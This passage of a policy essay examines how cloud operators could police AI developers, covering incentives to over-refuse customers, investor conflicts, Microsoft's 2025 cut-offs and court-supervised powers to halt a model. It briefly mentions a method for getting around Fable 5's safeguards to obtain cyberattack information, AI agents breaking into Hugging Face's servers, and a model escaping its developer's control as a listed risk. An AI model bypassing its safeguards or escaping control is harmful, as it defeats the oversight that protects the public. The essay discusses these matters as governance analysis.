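At the rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $390 million. If the operator keeps a tenth of that, *m* is $39 million. The largest fine in Commerce's 2024 proposal was twice the value of the deal, or $780 million. The operator should then refuse any customer it thinks is more than 5 percent likely to be a violator. Just above that threshold, it would turn away about 19 innocent customers for every violator.

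Banks have behaved similarly. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls. The next year Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction in London in November 2013, and they settled in 2014. Barclays had reason to drop these firms if the profit from serving them didn't justify the risk, even if it thought most of them were law-abiding.

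One remedy is to make the operator pay for wrongful refusals too. If it owed an innocent customer $390 million in the example, it would refuse only when it put the probability of a violation above about 37 percent. But an operator that could owe large sums for either mistake might fail to act in an emergency. It seems better to base the fine on whether the operator carried out the listed checks, so that it owes nothing if it did and a violator still got through. The operator then has no reason to refuse a customer that passed.

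Some overcaution is worthwhile in rare cases where the warning signs are strong and the harm might be a pandemic. But this is a poor defense of a rule that pushes operators to refuse small, foreign or unfamiliar developers, because familiarity is a weak guide to whether a developer tests its models.

### Investors, suppliers and competitors

The largest cloud companies own parts of the developers they would police. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by late 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to court papers from early 2025, Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic. Both developers have since raised more money, so the exact shares have changed. All three cloud companies also sell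 their own AI models.

These ties could make an operator too lenient with a developer it owns part of, or too harsh with a rival. A Federal Trade Commission staff report of January 2025 found that partnerships with developers could also give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have antitrust concerns about these relationships, but expect operator duties to make little difference to competition because the duties would affect only very large workloads. At the frontier, however, those workloads belong to the operators' main competitors.

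An episode in June 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to assess such a conflict. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models shortly before the Commerce Department restricted them, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times that cites one unnamed source. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, reports more specifically that Jassy told officials that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks.

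If these reports are right, Amazon warned the government about Anthropic, in which it had invested billions and which paid it for computing. That looks like an operator putting safety above its own money, but Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so the warning could instead have been self-interested. A law can't settle an executive's motives, but it can require operators to send such warnings to a regulator in writing, disclose their financial interests, and leave the decision to somebody without shares in either company.

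### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have some reason to fear that lawmakers will first require providers to count computing operations and later require access to code and data. A developer's code, training data and weights are among its most valuable assets. Even chip counts are commercially sensitive, and a provider that also builds models competes with the developers it serves.

Heim and colleagues' main reply is that providers can do most of the useful work with records they already keep. A law could bar a provider's employees who sell or train models from seeing those records. Once the records reach the government, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose them without authority, although that won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. A high threshold would keep ordinary users' records out of the system.

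### Three disputes over Microsoft in 2025

Microsoft had three public disputes about cutting off customers within a few months, each with a different source of authority behind it.

| Customer | What is established | What Microsoft disputes or has not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft | The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. It lost its Microsoft email and other services on July 22, sued in Delhi, and had them back by July 30. | Nayara called the suspension unilateral and without notice. Microsoft gave no detailed public reason and said it was talking to the EU about continuity of service. |
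| International Criminal Court | The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. He lost his Microsoft email account, as the Associated Press reported in May. | Microsoft denies that it ever suspended services to the court. It says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. |
| A unit of the Israeli defense ministry, which The Guardian identified as Unit 8200 | The Guardian and two partner outlets reported in August 2025 that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On September 25 Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. | Microsoft confirmed elements of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. It says its executives had not known what the unit was storing. |

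Microsoft, an American company, stopped serving the Indian refiner Nayara in India after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Neither the United States nor India had done so. Microsoft may have had good legal reasons, since it does a lot of business in Europe. But a refinery can't quickly replace its email, and Microsoft restored service only after Nayara went to court.

The court's case poses the most difficulty for the view that a government order is enough to make a cut-off legitimate. The American sanctions were lawful under American law, and Microsoft had to obey them. But the prosecutor worked for an institution that more than 120 countries had joined, and many of their governments thought the sanctions punished him for doing his job. Whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected the account matters for judging Microsoft, but is less important to other governments considering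 what might happen to their own officials.

Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit under its own terms of service, without a government order. It said it had reviewed its business records and had not looked at the customer's content. This is evidence that an operator can sometimes confirm misuse without reading private data, though Microsoft looked only because of a newspaper investigation. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first story. Human-rights groups that oppose private policing in other cases mostly welcomed the cut-off, which suggests that people's views of this power depend a good deal on whom it is used against.

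### Europe looks for its own computers

Foreign governments noticed these cases. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive in France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He answered under oath that he could not. In October the International Criminal Court confirmed plans to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

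The European Commission had already announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "gigafactories", very large AI data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Each site could host a training run of 10^26 operations, based on the earlier estimate that this takes 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The Microsoft cases gave the plan's supporters a simple argument, but they did not cause the plan, since Europe also wants these sites for industrial reasons.

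This matters for safety because, if the US government uses American cloud companies to pursue its own disputes, other countries will move work to operators outside US control. The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers gives them another reason to move, since it binds data centers that may have agreed only to buy chips. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments.

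In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to stop its cloud operations in Europe, and said it would write the promise into its contracts with them. This is sensible from a customer's point of view, but it also means that one of the largest operators has committed to fighting shutdown orders, and a safety regulator would have to overcome that resistance in a real emergency.

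European control of computing need not weaken oversight. A French operator under French law could check customers and report large runs as well as an American one, and the French government would trust the results more. The difficulty is getting governments to agree on thresholds and on whom to warn. Heim and colleagues suggest that industry standards for protecting privacy could help build trust, but they offer no finished plan for persuading other governments.

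### When the switch gets a second use

The British telecom company BT built a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block websites showing the sexual abuse of children. Hardly anyone objected to its purpose. In July 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use the same system against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge noted that the technology already existed, which made the order cheap to obey. In 2014 the court extended website blocking to sellers of counterfeit watches and jewelry.

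A shutdown system for AI could grow in the same way. Lawmakers might build it for models that help people make pathogens, then use it against models that infringe copyright or offend a minister. Loose drafting would make this easier. Heim and colleagues list disabling AI systems whose activity is "undesirable" as one use of enforcement, and that word could cover almost anything. Their example is a program that spreads like a computer worm, so they probably meant something narrow, but a minister could read the same word in a statute more broadly.

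Still, every extension of Cleanfeed came from a judge applying a published law, and BT could argue against it in open court. Critics knew who was responsible. Gradual extensions of a law are harder to object to when they happen inside an agency, as they arguably did with export controls. American officials developed those laws for weapons and machinery, and in June 2026 they used them to switch off an AI model that the public had been using for three days.

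### How fast should the government be able to stop a model?

The export-license letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its ban on access by foreign nationals included Anthropic's own employees. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that sorting users by nationality was impractical on a shared cloud service, so the company shut both models down worldwide that night.

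Anthropic thought the government was reacting to a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the method find a few minor, known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. This account comes from the company that lost the most from the order, and the government has not published its own evidence. The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

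The government issued the order quickly, as an emergency requires, but did not explain it. The order's effects went far beyond its wording, and there was room to suspect that the government was using a shutdown to bargain.

By contrast, a federal AI bill proposed by Anthropic would tightly restrict the power to block a model. Politico published a confidential draft on October 16, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and no other official could suspend one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's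 control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

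| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's draft bill | Occupational Safety and Health Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | One federal court in Washington | A federal district court |
| What the government must show | No specific reasons in its letter | An imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold, from a listed cause | A danger likely to cause death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it |
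| How long the first order lasts | Until the department lifts it; 18 days in this case | 45 days | 5 days at most, if the employer had no notice |

The 45-day figure comes from *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo could not confirm who wrote the 37-page draft, which does not name Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, removed most of the doubt by publicly defending the text.

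Cimino compared the court process to urgent action over workplace and chemical dangers. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that workplace accidents are ordinary harms, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. Mowshowitz wanted the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He noted that workplace law already works somewhat like this, since a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer hears about it.

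Mowshowitz called the government's treatment of Fable 5 a "terrible ad hoc" version of the power he wanted, and thought it had done lasting damage to relations with allies and to trust in American technology. He and Cimino agree that abuse is possible and that a court should be involved, but they disagree about what should happen to the model before the court rules.

In a real emergency, the short time available supports Mowshowitz's position. In the Hugging Face break-in, less than 12 hours passed between the first leak of internal information and the first command that the agents ran on the company's servers. The Commerce Department could hardly have prepared a detailed case for a judge in that time, on a Saturday, about agents whose owner nobody had identified. The draft's threshold would also have been an obstacle, because the break-in killed nobody and its known damage was far below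 $1 billion.

Cimino's position is stronger for long-lasting orders. If a 45-day order stopped a training run on 60,000 rented H100s, the idle chips would cost about $190 million. A government that could impose such a loss without proof could threaten a developer into doing almost anything. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration has already targeted, which is a reason both to suspect the company's motives and to take its worry seriously.

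The two sides may not need the same rule. A judge could grant a pause of a few days quickly, on limited evidence and without notice, and demand much stronger proof for a longer one. American surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance at once but requires an application to a court within seven days. The draft seems to put most of the burden at the start, when evidence is scarcest.

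Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws, and Cimino said the company welcomed further discussion of the blocking test and risk thresholds. He also said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. If it does, an impatient official might get around even a careful court procedure by sending another letter like the one in June.

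Cloud providers would probably have to obey an order under the draft even if it named only the developer. A federal injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps its target violate it. In 2015 a federal judge in New York applied this rule to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which had kept serving a copy of the music site Grooveshark after the court acted against the site's operators. The same rule could apply to a cloud provider that knowingly kept a blocked model running, even if the law created no new duty for operators.

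### What would make the power legitimate

One safeguard is a statute that limits operators' policing of AI to a short list of purposes, such as preventing biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Congress or a parliament would have to decide what operators may stop and why, instead of leaving it to a list of risky customers like those used in banking or to an order that the next president can revoke. The powers could still expand, but anyone who wanted a new use would have to ask for it publicly. An expiry date would force lawmakers to reconsider the statute.

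Narrow thresholds would exclude most of the customers in the precedents. Parler and Nayara used ordinary cloud services, and neither needed close to 10^26 operations. Operators should have the power to enforce safety rules only against customers above the threshold, and the law should not encourage them to use it on anyone else.

Operators should decide only whether a document exists or a number exceeds a threshold. Someone with public authority should decide everything else. The seven-day order suggested earlier could lapse unless a judge, rather than the official who issued it, renewed it. The criminal court's dispute with Washington shows that a lawful order can still look illegitimate to much of the world, so the judge should also check that the order's purpose is on the list.

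Customers whose service is paused need to know why and whom to contact. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give a customer clear reasons when they suspend service over illegal content. A safety law could require the same within, say, 24 hours of a pause, with details going to a judge instead if publishing them would help an attacker. An appeal should reach someone outside the data center company while the customer's work is still saved and its chips are still reserved.

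**Published statistics.** The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-liberties groups and academics wrote for social networks in 2018, recommend that companies publish how many posts and accounts they remove. Operators could likewise publish how many customers they checked, refused and paused, and how many won on appeal. But if only a few dozen customers are above the threshold, even totals might reveal who they are. Operators could delay publication and give the full record to a legislative committee in the meantime.

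An auditor should examine refusals as carefully as approvals, because penalties for missing violators make operators more likely to err by refusing. Auditors could pose as customers, as researchers did with company-formation firms, and send operators matched applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality or in whether the applicant competes with the operator's own models. An operator that treats them differently should have to explain why. The operator shouldn't choose the auditor, for the same reason that critics of Anthropic's draft didn't want developers choosing unlicensed evaluators.

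The good-faith protection proposed earlier has a model in American banking law, which shields banks from customers' lawsuits over suspicious-activity reports. Operators should have less protection when they cut off a customer than when they report one, because a report usually does less damage. They should lose the protection if they skip the notice or hide a financial interest from the regulator.

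Foreign customers are the hardest to satisfy because they can't vote for the legislators who write the statute. They could at least have the same right of appeal as domestic customers. If the chips are in another country, an order to stop a workload could go through that country's regulator, unless an attack is under way and there is no time. Some governments would refuse or delay, and a few dangerous workloads might run longer, but other governments would have less reason to build computing capacity outside any shared rules.
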